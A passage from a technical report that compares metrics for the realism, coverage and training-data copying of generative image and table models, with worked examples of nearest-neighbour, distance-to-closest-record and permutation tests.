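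A score of 0.4 on either metric therefore means that G does as well as a mixture of 40% real items and 60% useless ones. On CIFAR-10 the best generators scored about 0.4 for realism. A generator of chest X-rays scored 0.06 for realism and 0.03 for coverage, which Salvy and colleagues take as a clear sign that it is not fit for use. However, a score of 0.4 does not always mean that 60% of a generator's images are broken. The useless items in the CIFAR-10 tests were images of pure noise, and a generator whose every image is slightly wrong can also score 0.4.

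The clipped metrics still fail many of Räisä and colleagues' checks. When Salvy and colleagues ran the checks, Clipped Density passed 19 and Density passed 17. They dispute some of Clipped Coverage's failures. It failed two checks by scoring 0.947 and 0.941 for identical distributions, where the criterion required at least 0.95.

### Tests published in 2026

*CADMA* (2026) gives the clipped metrics some independent support, because it proposes a rival score. It tested the metrics by moving generated points step by step from six of seven clusters into the remaining one, so that the correct coverage fell from 1 to 1/7. It repeated the test with photographs, and in other runs it replaced the removed items with outliers. The average error over these four experiments was 0.213 for recall, 0.209 for Coverage, 0.035 for Clipped Coverage and 0.027 for the new score. Coverage does badly because a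 few generated items can lie in the balls around many real items at once. The new score pairs each generated item with at most one real item and counts the pairs.

Nishankar and colleagues found a worse fault in recall. Recall rose as they removed whole groups of images from a generated set, because the remaining images were further apart and the balls around them grew. A coverage score that uses balls around the real images instead fell steadily, as it should.

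Vashist and colleagues object to measuring fit with balls drawn around data points. They drew two different pentagons of points, one for real data and one for generated data. Precision, recall and Coverage were all 1.00 and the Fréchet distance was 0, which would indicate a perfect match. A ball extends in every direction, including those with no real data, so a generated point can fall inside it and still be unrealistic. They suggest averaging the distance from each generated item to its nearest real item for realism, and from each real item to its nearest generated item for coverage. These averages have no upper limit, so they can rank models but don't give the share of good items.

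Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, who introduced the clipped metrics, report a fault in them in *GICDM* (2026). Guidance makes generated images more typical and less varied, so it should lower coverage, but it raised the Clipped Coverage of a diffusion model from 0.64 to 0.83. They attribute the rise to "hubs", points in high-dimensional spaces that are among the nearest neighbours of very many others, whether or not the images are alike. One generated image of a bedroom was in the neighbourhoods of 64 real images.

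The correction rescales the distances around each real item until all real items have the same average distance to their neighbours. It then rescales each generated item to match, and rejects it if its scale is very different from that of the real items around it. After the correction, the generated bedroom lay in only 4 real neighbourhoods, and guidance lowered Clipped Coverage from 0.79 to 0.55. Clipped Density passed 23 of the 30 checks, up from 18, and Clipped Coverage passed 22, also up from 18. The uncorrected count of 18 differs from the earlier 19, and results on this benchmark vary with the random seed. With features from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the correlation between Clipped Density and human error rates on ImageNet rose from 0.67 to 0.82.

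Salvy and colleagues report some Clipped Density values above 1 in this paper, including 1.62 for the guided model, so they appear to have left out the final step that limits the score to 1. Readers cannot interpret such values as a share of good items.

Similar scores are increasingly applied beyond images. *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text* (2026) uses a pair of them to assess text collections for training language models.

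### Two scores do not reveal copying

The replay in the example had perfect precision, recall and coverage, and the highest density of the three programs. If the generated set G is a copy of the real set T, precision, recall and coverage are 1 for any dataset, any feature network and any k. This is because every generated item is at the centre of a real ball and every real item is at the centre of a generated one. The average distances that Vashist and colleagues propose are then both 0, the best possible value.

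Even damaged copies can get near-perfect scores. In another experiment, Vashist and colleagues encoded 5,000 photographs with the network that Stable Diffusion uses to compress images, added noise and decoded them again. They then compared the visibly damaged copies with the original photographs. At the strongest noise level, with k = 3, precision and recall were 1.00 and Coverage was 0.99. An equally large set of new, undamaged photographs would have a Coverage of only about 0.88.

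Comparing G with H instead of T removes this advantage, but a replay of T then scores the same as a fresh real sample would, as it does with FID. At k = 1 in Inception's feature space, Vashist and colleagues measured a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.52 for 10,000 real ImageNet photographs against 10,000 others. A flawless generator should score about the same. Alaa and colleagues added a third score, authenticity, to look for copies, while Salvy and colleagues leave memorisation to separate tests.

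## How does a distance test for copying work?

Realism and coverage scores are best when G is a copy of T, so evaluators test for copying separately. The usual test compares how close generated items and fresh real items (H) are to T. A model that has learned the distribution without retaining particular items should not, on the whole, produce items closer to T than the items in H are.

### Why a distance needs a comparison

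Suppose a generated patient record matches a training record in everything except one year of age and one kilogram of weight. If the table has three columns and ten million patients, almost every new patient has a match that close. If it has 50 columns and 200 patients, such a match is unlikely to occur by chance. The distance is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, an evaluator can look up the nearest training record for each person in H.

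Papers on image generators often print a gallery instead, showing a few generated images next to their nearest training images. Pairs that look different don't show that the model does not copy, because a search by pixel distance can miss the source of a copy that has shifted by two pixels, and a gallery is too small to catch rare copies reliably. Pairs that look alike are also hard to interpret, because readers cannot see how closely a new photograph would resemble its own nearest neighbour in T.

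### Ranking the distances

Meehan and colleagues turned the comparison into a statistical test. It has four steps.

1. Find the distance from each item in H to its nearest item in T, and do the same for each item in G.
2. Put all the distances in one list and rank them, giving the smallest rank 1.
3. Add up the ranks of the generated items and subtract m(m + 1)/2, where m is the number of generated items. The result, U, is the number of pairs of one generated and one held-out item in which the generated item is farther from T.
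4. Compare U with mn/2, where n is the number of held-out items, and divide the difference by its standard deviation:

z = (U − mn/2) / √(mn(m + n + 1)/12)

The null hypothesis is that a generated item is farther from T than a held-out item half the time. A z far below 0 suggests copying, while a z far above 0 suggests a poor fit, because the generated items tend to be farther from T than held-out items are.

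Suppose the held-out distances are 5, 6, 8 and 9, and the generated distances are 1, 2, 3 and 7. The generated items have ranks 1, 2, 3 and 6, which add up to 12, so U is 12 − 10 = 2. This is the number of pairs in which the generated item is farther from T than the held-out item, namely 7 with 5 and 7 with 6. In the other 14 of the 16 pairs, the generated item is closer. The expected value of U is 8 and its standard deviation is √12, or about 3.46, so z is about −1.7.

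The normal approximation gives a 4.2% chance of a z this low. The exact chance is 4/70, or 5.7%, because 4 of the 70 ways to assign four of the eight ranks to the generated items give a z this low. The approximation is better for larger samples, and Meehan and colleagues use it only when each set has more than 20 distances.

The z-score depends on the sample size as well as the amount of copying. In the example, the generated item is farther from T in 12.5% of pairs. With 40 items in each set, the same percentage would give a z of −5.8. With 10,000 items in each set, even 49%, which is barely below half, would give −2.4. Evaluators should therefore report the percentage itself, U/mn, alongside z.

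In a post on the UCSD ML blog, Meehan explains that average distances depend too much on outliers and on the choice of distance measure. The test therefore ranks the distances, even though comparing averages would be simpler. If the held-out distance of 9 were 900, the held-out average would jump from 7 to about 230, but U would still be 2.

### Testing each region separately

A single test on all the data can miss copying. Suppose half the real photographs are portraits, which resemble one another, and half are street scenes, which vary so much that any street scene is farther from the training set T than any portrait. A model produces 10% portraits and 90% street scenes, and both kinds are too close to T. When a generated image is paired with a held-out image of the same subject, the generated one is farther from T in only 30% of pairs. When the subjects are pooled, the figure rises to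 60%, because most of the generated images are street scenes and half the held-out images are portraits. The pooled result would therefore look like a poor fit rather than copying.

Meehan and colleagues avoid this by dividing the data into cells. They run k-means, a method that sorts T into k groups around k centres, and assign each item in H and G to the nearest centre. They then calculate z within each cell c, leaving out cells with too few generated items, and average the results:

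C_T = Σ P(c) z(c) / Σ P(c)

Here P(c) is the share of H that falls in the cell. In the photograph example, both cells have a negative z, so C_T is negative too.

Averaging can still hide copying. Suppose another model copies portraits but makes street scenes so blurred that they are farther from T than any real street scene. With 50 held-out and 50 generated images of each subject, the z-scores are −8.6 for portraits and +8.6 for street scenes, which average to a C_T of 0. Meehan notes in the blog post that C_T does not show whether a model copies somewhere, so evaluators need to look at the individual cells. In one of the variational autoencoders that Meehan and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, one cell had a z of −8.5 and contained blurry replicas of training digits. Another had a z of +3.3, and its images did not look like any training digit.

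C_T also doesn't account for how many items the model puts in each cell. A separate test compares each cell's share of G with its share of H to detect a model that generates too few items in a region without copying anything.

### What the test found

Meehan and colleagues first tried the test on kernel density estimators trained on two interlocking crescents. C_T was close to 0 at the bump width with the best held-out likelihood, and fell sharply as the bumps narrowed and the model began to copy T. The Fréchet distance, precision and recall barely changed over the same range.

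One older test responded slightly to copying. It mixes T with an equal number of generated items and predicts the origin of each item from its nearest neighbour. An accuracy of 0.5 is ideal, and a program that outputs every training item once scores 0. On handwritten digits, Meehan and colleagues generated only 10,000 items, so they had to use a random 10,000 training digits to keep the sets equal. This sample left out the sources of most copies, and the models that copied most got scores closest to the ideal. C_T does not need equal sets, so it can search all of T. By this test, the best model of the digits was still slightly overfit.

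Among the twenty variational autoencoders, whose likelihood bounds had not revealed overfitting, C_T was below 0 for the large models, above 0 for the small ones, and near 0 for those with the best held-out bound.

The last experiment used BigGAN, a generative adversarial network trained on ImageNet. Users can limit how unusual its random inputs are, which makes the images more typical and less varied. For three subjects (coffee, soap bubbles and schooners), C_T stayed well below 0 until the limit was almost at its loosest. This is weaker evidence of copying than the digit results, because a model that makes only typical images can come close to T without copying any of it. Meehan and colleagues also had only 50 held-out images per subject, which they divided into three cells of about 17 images each, below their own minimum of 20. At the loosest limit, the cells they describe as copied had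 z-scores of −1.46 and −1.00, which chance could easily produce.

### Looking for copies around each training item

A model may copy a few scattered training items that no division into cells will isolate. Bhattacharjee, Dasgupta and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Data-Copying in Generative Models*, therefore define copying for one training item at a time. A generated item is a copy of a training item x if some ball centred on x meets three conditions:

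- the ball contains the generated item;
- the model puts at least λ times as much probability in the ball as the real distribution does;
- the real distribution puts at most γ in the ball, so that the ball covers only close variations of x.

The copy rate is the share of the model's output that meets this definition. A perfect model has a rate of 0, and a program that replays T has a rate of 1, provided the real distribution is continuous. Bhattacharjee and colleagues set λ to 20 and γ to 0.00025 in their experiment. With these settings, if one real item in 10,000 falls in a ball, at least one generated item in 500 must fall there for the ball to count as evidence of copying.

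The evaluator can estimate the model's probability in a ball easily by generating as many items as needed, but the real probability is harder to estimate because a tiny ball may contain no real items except x. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count the training items in a larger ball and scale down. If a circle of radius 1 holds 1% of the training points in a plane, they estimate that a circle of radius 0.1 around the same centre holds 0.01%. Their method needs no held-out set. It finds the largest suspicious ball around each training item, draws a fresh generated sample, and reports the share that lands in any of the balls.

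They compared it with C_T on the two crescents, using 2,000 training points. Part of the model's output was slightly blurred copies of just 20 of those points. The rest was real data with added noise, which lay far enough from T to offset the copies in an average. The table shows when each method found statistically significant copying.

| Method | Perfect model | 10% copies | 20% copies | 30% copies | 40% copies |
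|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C_T, 1 cell | no | no | no | no | no |
| C_T, 5 cells | no | no | no | no | yes |
| C_T, 10 cells | no | no | no | no | yes |
| C_T, 20 cells | no | no | no | yes | yes |

This example shows convincingly what C_T can miss, but it is two-dimensional and was built to mislead C_T. The theoretical guarantee for the new method requires the number of generated items to grow with the square of the number of training points. Ignoring the other factors in the formula, this means 4 million generated items for 2,000 training points and 2.5 billion for 50,000 images. The scaling step also assumes that the real distribution is smooth at small scales. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that some such assumption is necessary, because without it any detector would need an arbitrarily large amount of data for some distributions.

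### The share of generated records closer to T

Evaluators of generated tables usually use simpler tests based on the distance to closest record (DCR), which is the distance from a record to its nearest neighbour in a set of real records. The most common test measures the share of generated records that are closer to T than to H. A generator that does not copy should score about 50% if T and H are the same size, and about 80% after an 80/20 split. Whitbread and colleagues use sets of equal size, so their target is 50%, and they also report the ratio between the distances to the two sets.

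With sets of equal size, Nnona found shares between 47% and 54% for every version of the CoRTeC generator. Chance can explain differences of this size from 50% in small tables. With 300 generated records, the standard error is about 3 percentage points.

*Creation begins with understanding*, which follows the protocol of an earlier table generator called TabSyn, keeps the unequal sets and subtracts the expected share:

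adjusted score = max(share closer to T − |T|/(|T| + |H|), 0)

Subtracting the expected share puts the target at 0 but makes scores from different splits hard to compare. The paper trains on 27,000 of the 30,000 rows in a table of credit card customers, so the expected share is 90% and an exact copy of T can score at most 0.10. On the Adult census table, where T has two-thirds of the rows, an exact copy can score 0.33. The paper still averages the adjusted scores over its datasets, which gives more weight to those with a larger held-out share.

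Ties cause another problem, because the formula counts a record only if it is strictly closer to T. A record equally distant from T and H is therefore treated as closer to H. Ties are common in tables with only categorical columns, where the distance is often the number of columns that differ. One of the paper's datasets, which describes cars, has six categorical columns and no numerical ones. With many ties, the share can fall well below its expected value, and the adjusted score will then be 0 even if the model sometimes copies. Dividing ties between T and H in proportion to their sizes would fix this.

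### The closest few per cent

The share of generated records closer to T is insensitive to rare copying. If 2% of 1,000 generated records are exact copies, the expected share rises only from 50% to 51%, and chance alone moves it by about 1.6 points. A test of the smallest distances detects rare copying better. *Empirical Evaluation of Structured Synthetic Data Privacy Metrics* (2025) uses a percentile, α, and calls the approach common in practice. The evaluator finds the distance to T below which α% of the held-out records lie, then divides the number of generated records below that distance by the number of held-out records below it.

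Suppose α is 5, a customary choice, and H and G have 1,000 records each. Fifty held-out records lie below the 5th percentile. Without copying, about 50 generated records should too, giving a ratio of 1. If 20 generated records are exact copies, we should expect 69 below the threshold and a ratio of 1.38, which is about two standard deviations above 1. The same copying raises the share of generated records closer to T by 0.6 standard deviations.

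The ratio is meaningful only if the generated and held-out samples are the same size. A perfect generator that produced 5,000 records would score about 5. Both searches must also cover the same real records. As printed, the paper's formula compares generated records with the whole real table but held-out records with only part of it. If that part is half the table, a perfect generator could score close to 2.

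*TabKDE* (2026) compares the whole distributions of distances to T and to H, which should largely overlap. However, its generator uses similar distances to set how much the generated records vary. It repeatedly splits the training data in two and measures how far apart records in the two parts lie. An overlap is therefore partly a result of the design, and a different copying test would be more informative.

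*Categorical Prior Lock-in* (Pelusi, Braghin and Trombetta, 2026) tests for copying without a held-out set. It divides the average distance from a generated record to the nearest original record by the average distance between an original record and its nearest neighbour. Language models that had only seen examples in a prompt scored above 1, and models fine-tuned on 10% or 50% of the table scored between 0.57 and 0.99. Because the distances cover the whole table, a ratio below 1 shows that the output is close to the table as a whole, but not that it is closer to the rows used for fine-tuning than to the rest.

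### The nearest and second-nearest neighbours

Researchers who study diffusion models often use the ratio test that Pai and colleagues applied to ImageNet subsets. It needs only the training set T and the generated set G. The test divides a generated image's distance to its nearest training image by its distance to the second-nearest. For a new image the two distances are usually about equal, so the ratio is close to 1. A copy has a much lower ratio because it is much closer to its source than to any other training image.

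*Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (Sterling, Bugallo and Tirer, 2026) also counts an image as memorised if the ratio is below one third. The paper compares standard diffusion models with models that add variables resembling velocity and acceleration to the noising process. On small greyscale versions of face photographs and CIFAR-10 images, the added variables delayed and reduced memorisation at a similar FID.

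The cut-off of one third is a convention. Sterling and colleagues take it from earlier papers, including one from 2025 by Xiangming Gu and colleagues. Falkiewicz and colleagues say that they follow the same 2025 paper, but they flag an image when the second-nearest distance is more than 1.82 times the nearest, which corresponds to a ratio below 0.55. An image at distance 4 from one training image and 10 from the next has a ratio of 0.4, so only Falkiewicz and colleagues' rule counts it as a copy. Some researchers use squared distances, for which a cut-off of one third is equivalent to 0.58 on ordinary distances.

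The test will flag some new items by chance, at a rate that depends on k, the number of dimensions in which the data really vary. If the training items are spread evenly around a new item, its nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches the second nearest, so the chance that the ratio falls below a cut-off τ is τᵏ. For k = 2, a cut-off of one third flags 11% of new items and a cut-off of 0.55 flags 30%. For k = 10, the figures are 0.002% and 0.25%. The test is therefore well suited to images, which vary in many ways, and much less so to a table with a few columns. Calculating the same ratio for the items in H would show how many flags to expect.

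Like duplicates in T, blending can hide copies from this test, because an equal mixture of two training photographs is about equally far from both.

### Fixed thresholds and authenticity

An evaluator can also call an item a copy whenever its similarity to some training item exceeds a fixed threshold. For images, researchers often measure similarity with a copy-detection network, which is trained to give an image and its cropped or recoloured versions nearly the same features. Marion and Wu do this with a threshold of 0.6. For tables, Pelusi and colleagues rescale the columns and count generated records within 0.01 of an original record as near-duplicates.

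A fixed threshold gives a count that is easy to understand, but a threshold that suits one dataset may not suit another. Passport photographs of two different people might exceed 0.6, while a heavily edited copy of a landscape might not. Counting the items in H that exceed the threshold would show how common such resemblance is without copying.

Authenticity, Alaa and colleagues' score for copying, adapts the distance threshold to each region of the data. For each generated item, the evaluator finds the nearest training item. The generated item counts as a likely copy if it is closer to that training item than any other training item is. Authenticity is the share of generated items that do not count as likely copies.

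The portraits on a line from the previous section show a weakness in the score. The training set T is the real portraits at 0, 1, 3, 6 and 10, and the varied program produced portraits at 0.4, 1.6, 4, 6.5 and 20. The portrait at 4 counts as a likely copy because it is 1 away from the training portrait at 3, whose nearest neighbour in T is 2 away. The portraits at 0.4, 1.6 and 6.5 count as likely copies for the same reason. Only the botched portrait at 20 counts as authentic, so the program scores 0.2.

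A perfect model does not have an authenticity of 1 either. A new item counts as a likely copy whenever it and its nearest training item are each other's nearest neighbours. For points scattered at random, this happens about 67% of the time on a line, 62% in a plane and close to 50% in many dimensions. A perfect model would therefore score between about 0.33 and 0.5, and evaluators who read the score as the percentage of original items would conclude that the model copies more than half the time. The proper target is again the score of H.

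*Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) describes a related measure of risk for tables. It counts the generated records that lie closer to at least one real record than that record's nearest real neighbour. This is the precision score of the previous section with k = 1, so evaluators can read the same number as evidence of realism or of risk. The paper also proposes a filter that removes generated records within a certain distance of a real one. Judging by Vashist and colleagues' comparison of real photographs, a filter with that radius would discard about half of a flawless generator's output.

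### Choosing the distance

The result of any of these tests can depend on which distance measure is used. A common choice for tables with numerical and categorical columns is the Gower distance, listed in the survey *Privacy Measurement in Tabular Synthetic Data* (2023). It adds up the differences in the numerical columns, usually after rescaling each to run from 0 to 1, and adds 1 for each categorical column in which the records differ. Nnona similarly sums the differences over all 15 columns of Adult, after rescaling the numerical ones.

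Categories can dominate such a distance. Ages in Adult run from 17 to 90, so if a generator copies a training row and changes the age by seven years, its output lies only about 0.1 from the source, whereas changing the occupation puts it at a distance of 1. Rescaling to the full range also shrinks differences in columns with extreme values. A few capital gains in Adult are close to 100,000, so a difference of 5,000 becomes 0.05. Dividing by the standard deviation would give that difference more weight.

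Pelusi and colleagues divide by the standard deviation but leave out the categorical columns, so on Adult they use only 6 of the 15 columns. Two people with the same age, working hours and other numeric values count as duplicates even if their jobs and education differ. Other approaches in the 2023 survey include sorting numbers into bins and measuring distance in a learned feature space, and some studies did not specify how they treated categories. DCRs from different papers are therefore rarely comparable.

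*Synthesis of Ovarian Cancer Multi-Omics Datasets* (2026) uses two blocks of measurements per patient, gene activity (RNA) and the number of copies of stretches of DNA. It rescales each block by the typical distance between nearest neighbours in T so that neither dominates the overall distance. It also finds each synthetic patient's nearest training patient in each block and reports how often the two are the same person. A copied patient would have the same nearest training patient in both blocks, even if noise had increased the overall distance.

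A learned feature space can put related rows close together without weights chosen by hand. *Contrastive Learning-Based privacy metrics in Tabular Synthetic Datasets* (2025) trains a network to produce such a space. In its experiments, relatively simple measures could do as well as more complex ones based on the privacy conditions in European data protection law. The choice of network is another detail for evaluators to report, since a different network may rank the neighbours differently.

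For images, Sterling and colleagues compare pixels directly, which is reasonable for their 32 × 32 pictures but can miss a copy whose colours have changed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a generator that applies a colour filter to its training images would pass their test, because its output is far from T in pixel space. Meehan and colleagues use a network separate from the models under test to reduce each digit from 784 pixels to 64 numbers. For BigGAN, they use Inception features, also reduced to 64 numbers. Falkiewicz and colleagues measure distances in the compressed codes that their generator works with, and note that these distances may not reflect similarity in meaning.

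Feature distances have the opposite weakness to pixel distances. A network that has learned to recognise schooners may place photographs of two different schooners close together, so a generated schooner can seem to be a copy of a photograph it hardly resembles. Comparing G with H partly corrects for this, because the same network also places real held-out schooners close to T. Researchers can check for the remaining error by looking at the closest pairs and by repeating the test with pixel distances to see whether it flags the same images.

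## When does closeness to the training set not mean copying?

Generated items can lie close to the training set (T) even if the model has copied nothing. For example, when a generator makes only typical items, they often lie closer to T than fresh real items do. In 2023 Stein and colleagues found that the available copying scores did not separate memorisation from other faults, such as poor fit and reduced variety. Majhi and Bagchi have since corrected much of this error for whole models, but their correction is exact only when the held-out set (H) comes from a random split.

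### Copying scores that hardly depended on T

Stein and colleagues first tested the scores on an easy case. They took a variational autoencoder trained on portraits, which builds each image in 62 layers, and set some of the layers to match a training portrait. The more layers they set, the more the output resembled that portrait. Two widely used scores responded correctly. C_T, Meehan and colleagues' data-copying score, should be negative when generated items are closer to T than held-out items are, and it turned negative once more than 15 layers matched. Authenticity, the share of generated items not counted as likely copies, fell from nearly 100% to 20%.

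The scores did much worse on 13 real generators trained on CIFAR-10. Stein and colleagues searched 100,000 images from each generator for copies and compared the share of copies with the scores. Authenticity did not distinguish generators that copied more from those that copied less, and C_T did only somewhat better. They then replaced T with test images the models had never seen, so neither score could reflect copying. Both scores stayed almost the same, so something other than copying was determining them.

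A small two-dimensional experiment suggested an explanation. The real data formed five bell-shaped clusters, and T, H and the generated sample (G) each had 1,000 points.

| Generator | C_T | Authenticity | C_T with T and G exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh points from the true distribution | −0.2 | 41% | 0.1 |
| Only the five cluster centres | −16.1 | 20% | −0.9 |
| Replay of T | −25.3 | 0% | −16.7 |
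| Clusters 1.5 times too wide | 7.2 | 47% | −0.6 |
| Clusters 4.5 times too wide | 18.4 | 77% | 1.4 |

The generator that outputs only the cluster centres never used T, yet its C_T suggests heavy copying, because training points are densest around the centres. Authenticity has a different fault, in that the worst-fitting generator scores highest. The same happened with photographs. Real held-out ImageNet images had an authenticity of 70%, while BigGAN images, which people could usually tell from real ones, had 92%.

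Changing a setting can reverse the sign of C_T without retraining the model. On ImageNet, the diffusion model DiT-XL/2 had a C_T of 34, but with strong guidance, which makes images more typical of the requested subject, its C_T was −43. Stein and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that any ImageNet generator copied at the pixel level.

The last column of the table shows the proposed repair. The usual C_T compares distances from G to T with distances from H to T, so it uses T twice and H once. The repaired score instead compares distances from T to G with distances from H to G, which treats the two real sets alike. It no longer flags the cluster centres, but on the CIFAR-10 generators it still did not track the share of copied images well.

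Stein and colleagues recommended searching for copies directly, by comparing a generated image's distance to its nearest training image with its distances to the k nearest. They admitted that this takes a lot of work and tuning. They used k = 50 for most datasets and k = 3 for ImageNet. Some of the matched ImageNet training images were at least as close to another training image as to the generated one.

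### A narrow generator that never saw T

Majhi and Bagchi use a simple example. Each real item is a point with ten coordinates, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The training set T and the held-out set H have 200 points each. Three generators draw 500 points from normal distributions of different widths without using T, and a fourth takes a fifth of its points from T and adds a little noise. The average distance from a held-out point to T is 2.14.

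| Generator | Average distance to T | z of the data-copying test | p-value after relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 0.7, no copying | 1.77 | −9.8 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, no copying | 2.18 | +0.7 | 0.74 |
| Standard deviation 1.3, no copying | 2.69 | +10.3 | 0.79 |
| Standard deviation 1.0, 20% copies | 1.80 | −3.7 | 0.0005 |

The narrow generator has a z of −9.8, which looks like much stronger evidence of copying than the −3.7 of the generator that really copies. The narrow generator's points lie about 2.2 from the centre on average, while real points lie about 3.1 away. A point nearer the middle of a cloud is usually nearer to everything in the cloud, including points the generator was not trained on.

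The data-copying test correctly rejects its null hypothesis for the narrow generator, but this rejection is not evidence of copying. More data does not solve this problem. Majhi and Bagchi prove that if a generator's points tend to be closer to T than held-out points are, the probability that the test flags the generator approaches 1 as the samples grow, whether or not it used T.

### Relabelling the real items

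Their remedy is a permutation test, which replaces the normal distribution with a reference made from the data themselves. It has five steps.

1. Collect real items in one pool and split it at random into T and H, with m items in each. Train the model on T alone and generate G.
2. Choose a statistic that is higher when G resembles T more than H. One example is the nearest-neighbour share, the share of generated items whose nearest real item is in T.
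3. Put T and H back together, choose m of the 2m real items at random and call them "training". Leave G unchanged and calculate the statistic again.
4. Repeat step 3 B times.
5. Count the relabellings whose statistic is at least as high as the original one. The p-value is (1 + that count)/(1 + B).

The null hypothesis is that the labels "training" and "held-out" are exchangeable given G, meaning that every way of assigning them is equally likely. A model's samples may resemble the kind of data it was trained on, but if it has not retained particular items, its samples will not tend to be closer to those in T than to others drawn the same way. For the narrow generator, Majhi and Bagchi used 1,999 relabellings, and about 1,820 of them gave a nearest-neighbour share at least as high as the real one, which gives the p-value of 0.91.

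A small example shows why the two tests give different results. The training set T contains 2, 5 and 9, and the held-out set H contains 3, 6 and 12. A copier outputs 2.1, 5.1 and 9.1, and a narrow generator outputs 4.4, 5.4 and 5.7. The held-out numbers lie 1, 1 and 3 from T, and every output from either generator lies less than 1 from T, so the data-copying test gives both generators the same result. The other test considers all 20 ways to label three of the six real numbers as training. The copier's outputs are all nearest to members of T, which is true under only one of the 20 labellings, so its p-value is 0.05. The narrow generator's outputs are nearest to 5, 5 and 6, so two-thirds of them are nearest to a member of T. The 10 labellings that put 5 in the training set all give at least two-thirds, so the p-value is 0.5.

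At the 5% level, the test flags a model that satisfies the null hypothesis at most 5% of the time, whatever the statistic or sample size. This guarantee depends on the random split, because without a random split a low p-value may mean only that the two real sets differ.

### Twenty-nine generators with known answers

Majhi and Bagchi tried the tests on 29 small generators trained on CIFAR-10 images. Sixteen were diffusion models, trained on 100 to 50,000 images, and 13 were variational autoencoders and GANs. They drew 500 images from each generator and counted an image as a copy if its pixel distance to some training image was at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images. They call this threshold the near-duplicate scale.

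Four diffusion models were clearly copying. The one trained on 100 images produced 483 copies, two trained on 200 images produced 401 and 394, and one trained on 500 images produced 103. Another 24 generators produced zero to six each. The last, a diffusion model trained on 1,000 images for three times as long as the others, produced 24, and Majhi and Bagchi set it aside as marginal. Every test in the table flagged all four copiers. The last column shows how many of the 24 non-copiers each test flagged at the 5% level, with a random split for every model that left some training images unused.

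| Statistic | Reference | Non-copiers flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Data-copying z | Normal distribution | 10 |
| Data-copying z | Relabelling | 5 |
| C_T, averaged over cells | Relabelling | 4 |
| Nearest-neighbour share | Relabelling | 7 |
| Near-duplicate count | Relabelling | 0 |
| Near-duplicate total over all smaller scales | Relabelling | 1 |

Relabelling halved the number of false positives from the data-copying z. Without relabelling, evaluators assume that z averages 0 for a model that does not copy, but its average under relabelling ranged from −10.8 for diffusion models to +14.8 for a GAN. The diffusion models' images were closer to every real image than real images are to one another, and the GAN's were farther away.

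The near-duplicate count is the number of generated images within the near-duplicate scale of a training image, minus the number within that scale of a held-out image. It flagged none of the 24. The count had an advantage because the researchers used the same scale to decide which generators were copiers. Both the count and the researchers' definition of a copier would miss a generator that mirrored or recoloured its training images.

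The count's decision also depends on the scale. Majhi and Bagchi varied the scale from 0.15 to 0.5 of the typical distance between neighbours for the six generators where the decision was close, and the decision changed for three of them. At 0.15 the count missed the copier trained on 500 images, and at 0.5 it flagged two non-copiers. They therefore recommend a statistic that adds up the number of distinct training images copied at every scale up to the chosen one, again minus the same total for H. Its decision changed for two generators, and it detected the 500-image copier at every setting. Its one false alarm in the table is consistent with chance, since a 5% test should flag about 1.2 of 24 non-copiers.

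Practice has been slower to change. *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025) still relies on the data-copying z. It supports this choice with an example where z is −3.74 for points placed close to training points and −0.04 for fresh points, but it does not test a generator that is merely too narrow. *Spectral Signatures of Memorization Basins in Diffusion Trajectories* (November 2026) counts memorised faces using the ratio test with a cut-off of one third, but does not report how many held-out faces would fall below that cut-off.

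### Dependence without reproduction

The nearest-neighbour share flagged seven generators that copied nothing, far more than the one or so expected by chance. These were correct rejections, because the null hypothesis under a random split is that G does not depend on which items were in the training half, and this is false for an overfit model. The clearest case was a GAN trained on only 50 images. Of its 500 output images, 83.6% were nearer to a training image than to a held-out image, but none was a near-duplicate.

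A model's output can easily be closer to the training set T than to the held-out set H without copying. Suppose that, by chance, 12 of the 50 photographs in T show white ships, compared with four of the 50 in H. The model may then produce many blurry white ships that are, on the whole, closer to T than to H but don't repeat any ship from T. This report calls this dependence without reproduction. Someone worried about copyright can use the near-duplicate count and ignore the overall closeness to T, but someone checking for overfitting should want to know about it.

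Limiting the test to near-duplicates also makes rare copying easier to detect. Majhi and Bagchi took a diffusion model that copied nothing and replaced some of its 500 images with slightly noisy copies of different training images. With 10 copies (2% of the sample), the near-duplicate count flagged the model in all five trials at both noise levels. The nearest-neighbour share flagged it in most trials only when there were 50 copies. By chance, about half of the 500 images have their nearest neighbour in T, give or take 11. Ten copies raise that number by only about 5, and 50 copies raise it by about 25. Near-duplicates hardly ever occur without copying, so ten are enough to flag the model.

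However, a near-duplicate count cannot reach significance at the 5% level unless the model copies at least five different training images, no matter how often it repeats them. If a model copies only one training image, even hundreds of times, a random relabelling still assigns that image to the training set half the time, so the p-value cannot fall much below 0.5. The lowest possible p-value is about 1/16 with four different copied images and about 1/32 with five. Evaluators who suspect that a model has memorised only a few images need to test those images individually.

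### Testing single images

Majhi and Bagchi tested memorisation of single images in Stable Diffusion v1.4. They used MemBench, a public collection of prompts that cause the model to reproduce known training images, and could still retrieve 61 of those images. Only 2.1% of the pictures generated from these prompts were pixel-level copies, and these reproduced five of the 61 images. Most of the memorisation consisted of a repeated layout, so they measured similarity with a copy-detection network instead.

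For each of the 61 suspected images, Majhi and Bagchi generated pictures from its prompts and took the median similarity of these pictures to the image. They needed to know how high this median would be without memorisation. The pictures' similarity to random images is a poor baseline because the caption describes the suspected image. A picture generated from "a red wooden chair by a window" will resemble the photograph behind that caption more than it resembles a random photograph, even if the model has memorised nothing. Majhi and Bagchi tested this baseline on 2,365 control images that the model had not memorised, counting an image as memorised if the generated pictures resembled it more than they resembled almost any random image. The test wrongly classified 596 of the control images as memorised.

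The correct comparison repeats the whole procedure on the controls. The researchers took 300 captions of non-memorised images, generated 12 pictures from each and measured the median similarity of these pictures to the caption's own source image. The p-value of a suspected image is then

p = (1 + number of controls with a median at least as high)/(300 + 1)

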